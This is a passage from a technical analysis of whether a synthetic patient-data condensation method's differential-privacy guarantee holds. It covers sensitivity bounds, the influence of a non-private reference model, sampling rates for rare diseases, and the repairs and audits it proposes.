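Here gᵢ is the gradient of artificial row i. This limits how far noise-free information can move one artificial row in one step, but not how many rows a single patient can affect.

Let G be the list of all m shortened gradients when a patient is in the data, and G′ the same list without that patient. Each row's gradient has a length of at most C in both cases, so the two versions of it can differ by at most 2C. Over all m rows,

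‖G − G′‖ ≤ √(m × (2C)²) = 2C√m

With 100 rows per class, m is 200 and the limit is about 28C. The published accounting measures the noise relative to C and applies the standard formula, which assumes that one patient changes the total by at most C. If a patient could change it by 28C, the noise would have to be 28 times larger to give the same protection.

One patient can in principle come close to this limit. Suppose the reference model's average prediction is 0.700 for the 100 artificial COVID-19 rows and 0.701 for the 100 real patients drawn in that step. The matching part of the error then pushes the artificial rows towards higher predictions. Replacing one real patient, whose prediction was 0.9, with another whose prediction is 0.6 lowers the real average to 0.698, so the matching part pushes all 100 artificial rows towards lower predictions instead.

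The weight α makes this reversal stronger. In the published settings, it is approximately

α = (1/9) × ℓ_pred / ℓ_match

so it grows as the gap between the averages shrinks. If the other class has a gap of 0.002 as well, the matching part outweighs the label part by about 14 to 1 in this example (treating α as a constant within the step). All 100 gradients would then reverse. If they were longer than C before the limit applied, the total change would be 2C√100, or 20C. If C is large compared with typical gradients, the change would be much smaller relative to C.

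### Influence through the reference model

The patient's record can also influence the release through the reference model. The hospital trains this model on all the real training records without noise, and the model then determines every gradient. The published privacy accounting covers the noisy updates but does not list this training separately.

This also affects how much sampling can reduce ε. Private training has a smaller ε when each step uses a small random sample, because a patient outside the sample has no influence on that step. Here, a patient whose record was used to train the reference model influences every step, even when the hospital doesn't draw that record for the sample.

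Even for the records drawn at each step, the sampling rate in the accounting looks too low for rare diseases. The accounting divides the number of records drawn by the total number of real records. With 50 rows per class, the rate for the myeloma data is 100 out of 37,000, or 0.27%. But 50 of those 100 records come from only 98 myeloma patients. If the method draws with replacement, as the description says, each of these patients has about a 40% chance of being in the sample. The standard formula also assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is included or excluded independently. Drawing a fixed number with replacement is a different procedure, in which the same patient can appear twice.

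For each artificial row, the method chooses a noise level between 0.25 and 2 times a base value, aiming to keep the noise no larger than the gradient. A patient whose record changes the gradient can therefore also change the noise level. Standard privacy accounting assumes that the noise level does not depend on the private records in this way. Counting every step at the lowest level would not fully solve this, because the noise level can itself reveal information. The accounting also uses one noise value per step, although levels can differ between rows, and the description does not explain how the method combines them.

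None of this demonstrates a leak. The privacy accounting is meant to hold even against someone who sees every noisy update, while an outsider sees only the final rows. One patient among tens of thousands may also change a tree model very little. The stated ε could therefore be correct, or nearly so, for reasons missing from the published argument.

### What would settle the question

A proof would have to show that one patient's effect on the entire update is limited, including the effect through the reference model. Zheng and Li (2024), in *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*, show how this can be done for a related method. They note that DP-SGD does not apply directly when the error compares two averages, because the real records have no separate errors. The matching part of Thakur and colleagues' method also compares averages.

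Zheng and Li instead limit the size of each real record's features, sum the features and add noise to the total. One patient can then change the sum by no more than the limit, however many artificial rows the method later adjusts to match it. The networks that compute the features have random weights, so no patient's data has influenced them. Zheng and Li calculate the sampling rate for each class and use the highest, which would be the myeloma rate in the example above.

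Other private methods also place the limit on real records. Chen and Selvan describe a version of gradient matching that limits each real record's gradient before adding noise to the average. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) does something similar for a method that generates data without training a model. There, one record can change the average by at most 2C divided by the number of real records, and the guarantee covers all the published outputs together. That limit shrinks as the number of patients grows, whereas the limit of 2C√m grows with the number of artificial rows.

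A simpler repair might suit Thakur and colleagues' method. The hospital could train the reference model with differential privacy, then calculate its average prediction for each class once and add noise. The condensation could reuse the private model and the noisy averages any number of times without increasing ε, because it would not use the real training records again. The averages would need little noise. Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so replacing one of 98 myeloma patients changes the average by at most about 0.01, and Laplace noise with a scale of 0.02 would give an ε of about 0.5.

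The private reference model would be the hardest part, especially with so few cases. Sarus' *DP-XGBoost* software could help, since it adds differential privacy to the same kind of trees. For Cox regression, *Benchmarking the Utility of Privacy-Preserving Cox Regression Under Data-Driven Clipping Bounds* (2026) compares how useful private versions remain on several datasets. The hospital would also have to protect the patients whose records it uses to tune the settings and decide when to stop training, or use public records for those steps.

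An audit could refute the stated ε without a proof. The auditor would have to retrain the reference model in every run, with or without one influential patient. They could then train a model on each release and use its prediction for that patient as the membership score. For the diabetes release with an ε of 0.560, an advantage reliably above 0.27 would show that the guarantee is false. A quicker first check is to read the demonstration code published by Thakur and colleagues and see which noise level and sampling rate it passes to the accounting.
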